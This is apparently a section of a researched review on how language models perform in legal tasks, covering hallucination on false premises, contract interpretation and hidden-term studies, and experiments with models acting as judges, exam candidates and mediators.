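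Models vary widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on a user's device and finds that the model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 such questions. The reported gaps between this model and others imply rates of about 26% for a Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of ordinary questions.

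In legal research, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) identifies questions with false premises as especially difficult, because a system must both find the relevant law and check the question's assumption. GPT-5 was fairly resistant to false premises, and its overall hallucination rate was 0% in several settings. The rate reached 46.6% in one setting on European data protection law when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers instead.

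Models can also err by rejecting a premise they cannot check. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B called copper horse armour "not a recognized item in the game" and gave the figure for golden armour instead. The copper armour existed, but the model's sources predated it. Thakur and colleagues therefore count such denials as failures.

Without documents, switching reasoning on reduced correct abstentions in eight of 13 models and increased them in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials, which were not counted as abstentions, and the finding changes if they are. With documents, the effect varied from model to model. A reviewer who supplies a complete contract may want the model to say firmly that a clause is missing, so these results are not a strong reason to switch reasoning off.

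### When the document contradicts what the model learned

Researchers test whether a model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) paired each of 450 factual questions, many about films and books, with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

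The models relied more on memory after giving their own answer. When the false statement came in a later message as a new source, Claude adopted it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. They were less likely to abandon well-known facts. In the same set-up, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most famous. Asking a model about the usual payment period before supplying the contract may therefore make it slightly less likely to accept an unusual one.

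Earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow their memory instead of the document. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in existing passages and found that models ignored the altered text about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent new passages and found that models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text, since a swapped name may clash with the sentences around it. That is plausible, but the models had also changed in the three years between the studies.

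*Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between a text and a model's memory harmed performance on every task that required knowledge, but not on tasks that required none. By analogy, a model might correctly copy a document's unusual definition of "month" but still use ordinary months when it calculates the payment date.

Users can influence whether a model follows the document or its own knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the five models followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, they still repeated the document's false statement in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

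That last result is a concern for disputes, where the file contains claims as well as agreed terms. If the supplier's letter misstates the law on floods, a model should use the letter to report what the supplier argues, but not to state the law. A model that defers to whatever text it receives could repeat the mistake as fact. The experiment used single sentences about simple facts, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen with a full set of arguments.

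### Does unfamiliar material cause more hallucination?

The evidence supports the common claim that models hallucinate more as material becomes less familiar, but only for some kinds of novelty.

An unfamiliar topic causes little trouble when the document contains the answer. The best models found nearly all the facts in Roig's documents about invented entities. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that models may even follow a document more easily when its subject is obscure, because they have no strong memory to compete with it.

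New things are riskier when the answer is missing. Even with retrieved passages, the models in the Minecraft test failed to abstain on about 44% of the questions about new items. But all of those questions were also unanswerable, so we can't tell from this test how much the novelty contributed. Familiar scenes seem to have contributed to the failures. Each question began with a short scene from ordinary play, such as riding a horse across a plain, and removing it increased correct abstentions in all ten models tested this way.

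An unusual term in a familiar kind of document poses a different problem from a new topic, such as an obscure chemical, because the model has a strong expectation about what the term should mean. For example, a routine contract might define a month as 28 days. The closest evidence comes from the altered passages. At the high end, models in 2021 ignored the text about 47% of the time. At the low end, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so less than 2% of the time when they saw a lone false statement. None of these passages was a contract that defined a term on page 2 and used it in a deadline on page 30.

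There is even less evidence about unfamiliar types of document. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* found that the better search method differed between two legal collections. It suggests language and document structure as possible reasons, but the collections differed in both, so their effects can't be separated. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a tester would have to keep the questions, the document length and whether the documents contain the answers the same. A firm could do this with its own contracts by changing a few ordinary definitions to unusual ones, asking the same questions about both versions, and counting how often the model still gives the answer that was right before the change.

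## How well do models interpret contracts?

Models can often predict a missing contract term, but they are much less accurate when the term is unusual. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman hid terms from real contracts and asked people and models to predict them. Six leading models were right 88% of the time and practising lawyers 59%. In a larger set of contracts, the models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the hidden term departed from commercial custom. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a test measures interpretation.

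### Finding a clause

Most contract review involves simpler questions. A lawyer reviewing a company for a buyer may need to know which of its contracts limit liability, or which end if the company changes owners. Two datasets from 2021 shaped how researchers test this. CUAD, by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains contracts in which experts marked the important clauses. ContractNLI pairs contracts with statements, and a program has to decide whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

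*ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on 41 categories of clause, using three measures. One is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the relevant clauses that it finds). It is twice their product divided by their sum. If a contract has ten clauses that limit liability, and a model finds six of them and flags nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.75. A model that finds all six such clauses in another contract, but also flags four irrelevant ones, gets the same score, even though its mistakes only waste a few minutes of a lawyer's time and the first model's leave four limits on liability undiscovered.

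Jaccard similarity measures how closely the model's extract matches the correct passage by dividing the text they share by all the text in either. If a clause has 40 words and the model quotes it along with the next 40, the extract scores 0.5. The remaining measure, called "laziness", is how often a model wrongly replies that there is no related clause. This error is as hard to check as fabrication, because the reviewer has no extract to look at.

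*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models notice faults in contracts. An automated process makes ten kinds of small change that could affect whether a contract is enforceable or create a hidden liability. Legal experts then review the altered contracts. The researchers know which faults they planted, so they can count how many a model misses.

A model's score on one kind of clause may not predict its score on another. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) cites a study of privacy policies in which a model's success on one legal question did not predict its success on others, even within a very narrow field. Roig's high scores for finding facts don't carry over directly to contract clauses either, because a limit on liability may be spread over a definition, a cap and an exception. Grimmelmann and colleagues oppose using today's models to interpret law,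 but they accept that researchers can test clause detection by comparing a model's answers with a curated set of agreements.

### Hiding a term

When a contract doesn't cover a point that the parties later dispute, a court may supply the missing term, often by asking what they would have agreed to. Arbel and Hoffman tested how much of the answer readers can infer from the rest of the contract. They deleted a term from signed contracts, described a dispute that the term would have settled, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

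They began with three contracts from PACER, the paywalled database of US federal court records, and invented a dispute for each.

- A talent agency had booked a rapper for a European tour, and he cancelled a show after a fall. The hidden term gave the agency its commission even if a show did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.
- An injured worker had hired a law firm for a third of any payout, or 40% once the firm had filed a complaint. A day after signing, the worker accepted $60,000 from the employer without consulting the firm. The hidden term still gave the firm its full fee.
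- A drinks company told its bottle supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden term let the supplier charge for stock that it held because of an order or forecast.

The readers included 77 law students, who did slightly better than the public. Each model answered 20 times without web access or other tools, at temperature zero where its developer allowed it. Readers were told in the question to rely on the contract and their own estimate of the missing clause, and the options appeared in random order.

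| Readers | Average over the three disputes | Bottle dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 465 members of the public | 55% | 61.6% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% | 37.5% |
| Six models | 88.3% | 70% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT 5.4 scored between 88% and 97%, Qwen 3.6 scored 82% and GLM 5.1 scored 70%. Most lawyers who got the bottle dispute wrong thought the buyer had to pay only for signed purchase orders. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's own summary of the study, says the lawyers' comments showed that they thought this was the industry's usual arrangement.

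The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks in the table. The models' scores come from 120 runs on only three contracts, and repeating a question adds little independent evidence. The differences between lawyers, students and the public were not statistically significant. Members of the public earned about $12 an hour, plus a chance to win a gift card if they answered correctly, and some may have skimmed the long contracts.

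Another section of the tour contract also narrowed the possible answers. It stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Arbel and Hoffman point out that this leaves open how much commission was due, but it rules out the two options under which the agency got nothing. A model that found the sentence therefore had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Only 32.2% of the public chose the right answer, which suggests that many people missed the sentence. Part of the models' advantage on this contract may therefore come from better grounding.

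A follow-up question tested the details of the hidden term, such as the price that the bottle supplier could charge. Models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, and people about 26%. But in the 84 runs where a model correctly said that the drinks company had to pay, it never chose the right price. In 81 of them, it chose the price in the contract's first section instead of the one the hidden term set.

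### How much came from the contract

To test whether the models were using the text at all, Arbel and Hoffman gave them only each contract's title and told them the contract had been left out by mistake. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. The models beat guessing by 63 points with the contract and by 43 points without it, so they kept about two-thirds of their advantage. This matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular contract's wording.

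Although the average doesn't show it, reading the contract clearly improved the models' accuracy in only one of the three disputes. Without the contract, their accuracy on the tour dispute fell almost to the level of guessing. On the bottle and legal-fee disputes, they did at least as well without it.

The researchers also redrafted each contract to favour the other side, while keeping the questions and options the same. Accuracy fell to 60%, but the two accounts of the study seem to disagree about what that figure means. The article treats it as the models' success rate on deals that depart from the norm, which would mean they got the reversed deal wrong 40% of the time. Hoffman's summary describes the models as switching to incorrect answers, which implies that the original contract's answer still counted as correct. That would mean they kept giving the old answer 60% of the time, even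 though the new text no longer supported it. On either reading, the models often failed to follow the text, and the article calls them "excessively obstinate".

Another check used 145 recently filed agreements and asked models which of two sides should win a dispute. For each model, the researchers picked out the disputes that two other models had mostly got wrong without the contract. Supplying the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, about what random guessing would achieve. The models also tried to write the missing provision. By GPT 5.6's grading, they succeeded 53% of the time from a description of the dispute and 61% of the time with the contract.

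### Recent contracts and unusual terms

The larger test used 119 commercial contracts from US securities filings, most of them from 2026. A separate model prepared the questions, and each of the six tested models answered once per contract. Overall, 87% of their answers were correct, and every model scored between 84% and 92%.

The models did best on standardised documents, scoring 98% on promissory notes and 95% on credit agreements. They scored 76% on employment agreements, 67% on registration rights and 61% on indemnification, where one party agrees to cover another's losses.

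Arbel and Hoffman then had a model classify each hidden term by whether it followed the usual market or legal rule. Accuracy was 93.6% on the usual terms and 59.8% on the unusual ones. These figures and the overall average imply that only about 22 terms were unusual, so the 59.8% could easily be off by 20 points. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a convention. One let a licence holder transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

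The researchers note that a model that only recited standard terms would score close to zero on the unusual ones, so the models probably did learn something from the text. No people read these 119 contracts, although the researchers claim that 60% is better than any human group managed. The closest comparison is the bottle dispute, where the real term went against what the lawyers expected. The models scored 70% on it and the public scored 62%.

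### Memory and earlier advocacy

Memorization cannot explain how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on most of the 119 contracts, because their training data ended in August 2025 and 112 of the contracts were filed later. On those 112, they scored 91.1% and 88.4%, the same as their overall rates. They had presumably seen many older contracts with similar wording, but that would give them only the general knowledge of deals they had already shown when tested without a contract. Of the three original contracts, the researchers found only the bottle agreement freely available online, and the models did worst on it.

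The researchers were not neutral about the outcome, since Arbel and Hoffman (2024) had already argued in *Generative Interpretation* that models were good enough to help interpret many contracts. In the new study, they registered their main hypotheses in advance and kept using the same models when newer ones came out. They also report results that don't help their case, including an attempt to predict which contracts would be difficult, which worked once, failed once and showed no reliable benefit overall. These are useful precautions, but the article is still a draft.

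### Agreed terms and disputed ones

A more serious limitation is that the parties had agreed on every term the researchers hid. A contract may be silent on a point because the parties agreed on it but didn't bother to write it down, because nobody thought of it, or because they disagreed and left it vague so that they could sign. Arbel and Hoffman say that their test best fits unwritten agreements and shows little about disagreements, where there is no shared intention to recover.

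Their examples of deliberate vagueness include many "reasonable efforts" clauses. Clause 7 of the supply contract is also a "reasonable efforts" clause. If the parties chose that wording because they couldn't agree on anything more exact, the 88% is not evidence that a model can work out what the supplier had to do.

Cases that reach court may also be harder than the ones in the study because, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, people tend to settle when they can predict the result. Written terms may leave clues elsewhere in a contract, like the sentence about cancellation in the tour agreement. Unwritten terms leave fewer clues, which could make them harder to predict. But people are more likely to write down what isn't obvious, so unwritten terms could instead be easier to predict. The researchers aren't sure which effect is stronger.

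This kind of prediction is also risky in ordinary contract review. Answers that score well in the study would be fabrications if the user wanted to know what the document says. For example, a 5% discount for late delivery may be typical of the industry but absent from the supply contract. A user should therefore ask whether a term exists before asking what it would probably have said.

### Judges and ordinary meaning

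Some judges have used models to interpret the wording of legal texts. An early example is Judge Newsom's 2024 opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case involving a trampoline. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. He then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether the trampoline counted as landscaping, and got a yes from both. The court decided the case without settling what the word meant, and Newsom proposed only that judges consider using models in this way. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each.

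Newsom was reassured that the models' answers in *Snell* matched his own sense of "landscaping". Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what he would have done if the answers had differed from it. They put his two questions to GPT-3.5 1,000 times, and it answered "yes" in 12.4% of runs, "no" in 7.8% and "maybe" in the rest. When they rewrote the questions in casual English, it answered "yes" in 6.6% and "no" in 42.4%. This is consistent with the sensitivity to wording that Purushothama and colleagues found.

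Arbel and Hoffman cite a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. That figure covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how many judges have asked a model what a legal text means.

### Whether there is a right answer

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether a model interprets law correctly. Their argument has four steps.

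1. A method can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.
2. To show that a model measures legal meaning, researchers must compare its answers with an accepted outside standard.
3. Legal meaning has no such standard. If it had one, nobody would need to interpret legal texts.
4. Experiments can therefore show only how closely a model matches other measures of meaning, such as surveys, dictionaries or judges' opinions.

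Norman and colleagues' tests of model judges showed that the first step is sound. Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work shows why the second is also hard to reject. They asked an early OpenAI model about a prenuptial agreement that depended on when "a Petition" for divorce was filed. The question was which date counted if one spouse filed, withdrew the petition and filed again years later. The model gave the second filing a probability of 94.72% and the first 0.68%. Those probabilities describe the model's preference and can't establish which date the couple meant.

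Comparing models with surveys helps only if people accept the survey as the standard. Engel and McAdams compared ChatGPT's reading of statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Grimmelmann and colleagues report that three of the four ways of asking ChatGPT gave results significantly different from the survey's. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the study's "probability" is only the chance that the model answers yes, not a direct measure of how people would understand the word.

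When the question is what two parties agreed, the hidden-term experiment counters the third step, the claim that no experiment can show whether a model is correct. Contract law usually aims to give effect to what the parties intended, and a term they negotiated and signed is good evidence of that. A model can clearly be wrong about such a term, as all six were on five of the contracts.

Asking a model to restore deleted text does not test how well it resolves disputes about words that are in the contract. The policy in *Snell* contained the word "landscaping", and clause 7 contains "reasonable efforts". If researchers deleted "reasonable efforts" and a model restored it, they would learn that the model could predict the phrase, but not that it could correctly decide whether the supplier had to pay for air freight.

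Arbel and Hoffman knew the exact wording of the hidden terms but still had to do some interpreting. The bottle term covered stock made because of a forecast and also mentioned stock held for more than three months. In the dispute, the supplier had relied on a forecast and then held the bottles for several months. Under one option, the buyer had to pay because of the forecast, and under another, because of the delay. Arbel and Hoffman counted only the first as correct. They say it is the better reading but admit that the clause's grammar is awkward.

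Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that evidence supporting one method of questioning a model does not validate other methods. Success at choosing among four outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model can write the missing term or answer an open question about that term.

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note that a judge who consults ChatGPT is using a commercial product, and argue that its design can encourage accidental misuse or deliberate abuse. They also argue that small changes to the prompt can change a model's answer about what words mean, so users can steer it towards what they already believe. They conclude that lawyers and judges risk relying on models inappropriately, and recommend using them alongside other evidence of meaning.

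The hidden-term experiment partly addresses the first point, because a model's score against a known term is informative however the company built the product, but a new version would need a new test. The experiment doesn't address the second point, because its questions, unlike those in a lawsuit, did not come from people with money at stake.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side disclose its model, prompt and settings so that the other can run its own test, with a judge weighing the results. They also suggest that parties could name a model and a method in the contract. Grimmelmann and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of that idea. They argue that if small details can change the answer, the parties would have to settle them in advance, but many depend on a dispute that hasn't happened yet. They also ask why parties who can foresee the dispute wouldn't simply negotiate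 the term.

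## How well do models decide disputes?

How well models decide disputes depends on what counts as a good decision. In one experiment, GPT-5 made no mistakes in applying the governing law, while federal judges made some. But when three models were tested on a Polish examination for procurement judges, the highest-scoring written judgment earned 37 points out of 100. In a third study, researchers measured how often small models picked the party that actually won. The best single-model results were 78% for one type of dispute and 73% for another, compared with about 66% for always picking the usual winner.

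### Three standards for a decision

Testers can compare a model's decision with the court's, ask experts to assess it, or check it against the law the model had to apply.

Agreement with court outcomes is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of how well a model decides disputes, because the court may have made a mistake or heard witnesses whose evidence isn't in the file. This measure also gives full credit to a model that picks the right party for a bad reason.

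Experts can assess the reasons for a decision as well as the verdict, but their time costs more. Their opinions may also depend on whether they know a machine wrote the decision.

A tester can check a model against stated law by writing a case that the law clearly settles, then changing a detail that should not matter, such as how likeable a party is. If the verdict changes, the model got one of the two versions wrong. The test requires no court or panel, but it works only where the law gives a definite answer.

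The three standards can give different results for the same verdict. Suppose a judge in the supply dispute hears the supplier's manager give evidence, believes that air freight would have bankrupted the company, and finds for the supplier. A model that has only the file finds for the buyer. Its verdict doesn't match the court's, but commercial lawyers who read the same file might think its reasoning was excellent. Now suppose the tester adds that the supplier is a family business, and the model switches to the supplier. Its verdict now matches the court's, but it changed because of a fact with no legal bearing on the case.

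### The same cases for judges and models

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, taken from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed or departed from precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question. The researchers compared the versions to see how much each factor affected the verdicts.

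Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way in the earlier experiment. The judges showed the opposite pattern. The defendant's character influenced them, though Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that it did so only at the margins (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

The result for the model is more reliable than the result for the judges. A researcher can run a model many times, but if each of the 31 judges decided one version, only about eight judges decided each version. Two or three unusual judges could have changed the pattern. An experiment this small might also have missed a real effect of precedent on the judges.

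The follow-up, "Silicon Formalism", used a newer model and more judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a passenger was hurt in a car accident while a friend was driving. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule ties the answer to a definite fact, as in "apply the law of the place where the accident happened". A standard requires the judge to weigh the circumstances, as in "apply the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute". In the supply contract, the delivery date works like a rule, and "reasonable efforts" is a standard.

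GPT-5 got every answer right. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

The question in that case was which jurisdiction's law applied, and it had a correct answer under both the rule and the standard. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it could apply law that settled the matter, but not what it would do where competent judges disagree. GPT-4o, which followed precedent closely in the war crimes case, gave both verdicts on 43% of the appeals that had split real courts.

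### Fidelity or poor judgement

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one that decides by legal rules alone. Many litigants would welcome such a judge. A supplier shouldn't lose a case because the buyer's owner is more likeable. A party who can't afford a lawyer who tells moving stories has the most to gain from a judge who ignores those stories.

Posner suggested in his lecture that this strength may also be a weakness. The students had been just as formalist, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He argued that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, while real decisions also reflect experience, social context and the courts' place among other institutions. He said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

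The right reading depends on what the law requires. Clause 7 sets 3 March as the delivery date, and a judge who moved the date out of pity would be rewriting the contract. But "reasonable efforts" requires a judge to weigh the circumstances, which might include the supplier's finances. A model that dismissed the cost of air freight as a plea for sympathy would misapply the clause.

Posner and Saran's experiments don't show whether a model would ignore hardship even when it is legally relevant, because the sympathetic details they used were all legally irrelevant. A better test would put the same hardship into two cases, one in which the law makes it relevant and one in which it doesn't. A model with good judgement should respond to the hardship only in the first case. A model that ignored it in both would have passed Posner and Saran's test but would get half of the new one wrong.

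A user may not be able to fix this with instructions. Posner and Saran tried several prompts designed to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, and none succeeded. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may respond differently.

### A judges' examination in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, such as a complaint from a company that lost a tender. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the first two parts of the chamber's entrance examination, a knowledge test and a written judgment. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. Each used a search system that supplied statutes and past rulings, and had the same time limits as human candidates. The researchers submitted the first answer without corrections.

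GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the 50-question knowledge test and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because a rate limit on requests left time for only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. The examiners had expected more than 90%, and some thought a person with access to the statutes would have answered every question correctly.

The researchers chose this search system because it did best on questions from earlier years, where GPT-4.1 scored 88.4%. On the new questions, GPT-4.1 would have scored 84% with a simpler system that included the answer options in its search. The new questions may have been harder, and with 50 questions the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Still, a firm that tunes a system on old cases should expect some of the improvement to disappear on new ones.

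The models were much better at checking formal requirements. Across 101 cases, GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal, with 98.6% accuracy on average.

For the written part, each model wrote a judgment from the facts of a case. The official examiners marked it out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. GPT-4o also marked the same judgments against the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

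| Model | Substance, examiners (of 90) | Language, examiners (of 10) | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 5 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

A candidate needs 50 points to pass and must avoid fundamental errors. All three models scored below 50 and made errors that would have disqualified them anyway. None earned any points for its use of legal provisions. The models cited articles that don't exist, applied real ones to the wrong issue, and got the composition of the judging panel wrong. GPT-4.1 also raised a legal problem that the case did not contain. Even so, the examiners admitted that the judgments had looked sound at first glance.

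GPT-4.1 got a higher mark than Claude, even though its ruling was flawed and Claude's was largely correct. Claude's reasoning was inconsistent, and the examination gives much more weight to how candidates apply the law than to which party they rule for. Grading on the outcome alone would have put Claude first.

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments. It gave each of them 28 points for legal provisions, where the examiners gave zero. The examiners' marks for the best and worst judgments were 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only five points apart. GPT-4o had been given the correct analysis, so a missing answer key can't explain the inflated marks.

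This is strong evidence against using that model as an examiner, but weaker evidence about how well models write judgments in general. Each model wrote one judgment on one case. The examiners knew that machines had written the judgments, though they insisted that this didn't matter because the work was so unlike a human candidate's. Some of the errors may have come from the search system that all three models shared, which often retrieved rulings with similar wording but on a different legal point. Karp and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more help from specialist lawyers. Developers have since released much stronger models.

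The gap between how well models choose answers and how well they write judgments will probably last longer than the specific marks. Karp and colleagues cite a Brazilian study with a similar result, in which models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar examination but did badly when they had to draft legal documents. A vendor's claim that its model passed a multiple-choice law examination is therefore weak evidence that the model can justify a verdict on clause 7.

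### The winner, the demands and the arguments

A verdict usually contains several smaller decisions. The buyer in the supply dispute, for example, might win overall but lose its claim for interest. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide which party had the stronger case, whether each demand should succeed, and whether each argument was strong or weak.

They used 104 Indian disputes over motor insurance and 351 disputes over internet domain names, in which the holder of a protected name complains that someone else has registered it. They tested three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, at temperature zero. The table compares the best single-model result with the score for always giving the most common answer.

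| Decision | Insurance: most common answer | Insurance: best model | Domain names: most common answer | Domain names: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party | 66% | 78% | 67% | 73% |
| Each demand | 60% | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Each argument | 56% | 58% | 54% | 71% |

In the insurance disputes, the models were much better at picking the winner than at deciding demands and arguments, where the best model barely beat a program that gave the same answer every time. In the domain name disputes, the best model beat that program by 17 percentage points on arguments but by only one on demands.

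One insurance case shows how a model can pick the winner and still misread an argument. A truck owner insured his vehicle on 19 December 2002 and reported it stolen on 23 December. The insurer claimed the theft had happened on 18 December, before the policy began, and that the owner had shown its inspector a different truck. It also admitted that its inspector had been negligent. A police report supported the owner, and GPT-4o-mini correctly chose him. But it listed the admission of negligence as one of the insurer's strong arguments, while explaining that the admission could undermine the insurer's position.

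Some models' accuracy depended heavily on whether they rated the arguments before deciding. When Mistral only had to name the stronger party, it was right in 44% of the insurance disputes, worse than tossing a coin. When it had to rate every argument first, it was right in 77%. GPT-4o-mini only went from 69% to 70%, so a user can't assume that asking for more steps will help every model.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on new disputes. The researchers removed insurance cases without a clear winner. The table also gives the best result from up to nine combinations of model and prompt, and with only 104 insurance disputes, the 78% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The models also worked from summaries of published decisions. Pawar and colleagues withheld the ruling from the models, but a judge who has already decided a case may describe the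 facts in a way that supports the ruling, and some of that slant could survive in a summary.

The ground truth for demands and arguments is less reliable than for winners, because GPT-4o-mini read each decision and labelled which demands had succeeded and which arguments the judge had favoured. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's reading. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models tested, and it scored the 71% for arguments in the domain name disputes. It may have been the best at judging arguments, or it may have scored well because it tends to read cases the same way when judging as when labelling.

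### A lean towards one type of party

Mistral named the complainant as the stronger party in all but two of the 351 domain name disputes. Complainants had won 234 of them, so Mistral scored 67%, although its answers gave almost no information about individual cases.

The other two models leaned the same way, though less heavily. The setting Pawar and colleagues rate best for these disputes used Llama, and it identified only 31% of the cases the respondent had won. Since its overall accuracy was 72%, it must have identified about 92% of the cases the complainant had won. It was therefore more than eight times as likely to give the wrong verdict when the respondent had won as when the complainant had.

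Pawar and colleagues left the cause of the models' lean towards complainants for later research. Respondents in domain name disputes often don't reply, and then they usually lose the name, so the models may have learned from published decisions that complainants tend to win. If so, the lean could make a model more accurate while treating respondents unfairly, and an overall score wouldn't show the unfairness.

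Results from three small models on one type of dispute can't show how common this problem is, or whether models favour companies over individuals. A firm can test its own model by collecting equal numbers of disputes that buyers and suppliers won, then comparing the error rates for the two groups. In the supply dispute, the rate that matters to the supplier is how often the model rejects suppliers who deserved to win.

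### How closely experts agree

If experts disagree with one another, a model can't agree with all of them. A fair comparison therefore asks whether the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree among themselves. Raw percentages can mislead here, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

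Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two judges agree on 80% of cases, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance when one answer is very common. If each judge finds for the buyer in 90% of cases, both would do so by chance in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), and both would find for the supplier in 1%. Chance agreement is then 82%, so kappa is slightly below zero. In the domain name disputes, Mistral's 67% also gives a kappa of about zero, while Llama's 72% gives about 0.27.

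*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used kappa to compare a model's ratings with those of legal experts. In simulations of 330 real civil disputes from China, models played the parties and a mediator, who helps the parties reach an agreement but can't impose one. DeepSeek-V3 then rated the simulated mediations on five-point scales. For each of three ratings, three experts independently scored the same 50 mediations.

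| Rating | Kappa between experts | Kappa between DeepSeek-V3 and experts |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied the parties were | 0.344 | 0.358 |
| How far the parties came to agree | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| How likely the dispute was to go to court | 0.613 | 0.672 |

The two columns measure slightly different things, although they look almost the same. Chen and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared the model with the experts' majority vote. A majority vote varies less than one person's opinion, so it is easier to agree with.

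Suppose, for example, that three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a fourth expert who is just as good agrees with it 74% of the time. A model that agreed with the majority only 68% of the time would look as good as the experts, because they agree with each other at that rate, but it would be right on only about 73% of the questions. In the mediation study, the model may also have been a little worse than a typical expert, even though the kappas match. But with 50 cases for each rating, differences of a few hundredths in kappa mean little.

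Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus judged how much the parties had come to agree, their kappas with one another ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, but their kappas with the experts were only between 0.52 and 0.54. Leading models also agreed with one another more than with the courts on the split appeals.

None of the ratings was a verdict on who should win, so the study can't show that a model decides disputes as well as an expert. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default model for the simulations, so it often rated conversations it had written itself. It did worse when it had to support a proposed settlement with law, naming about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the disputes. A search tool that returned ten provisions raised this only to 36%. That fits the Polish result, in which three models with access to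 the statutes scored zero for how they used them.

Success at mediation may not carry over to deciding cases. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) compared messages that GPT-4o and people wrote to help the parties in 50 invented disputes. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message rated the model's as equal or better in 84% of the disputes. None of the writers or evaluators had experience as mediators, so this isn't a comparison with professionals. People also lost marks because they often proposed a specific solution or said who was at fault. A mediator may be wise to avoid both, but someone who decides the supply dispute has to say whether the supplier broke the contract.

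### Live disputes

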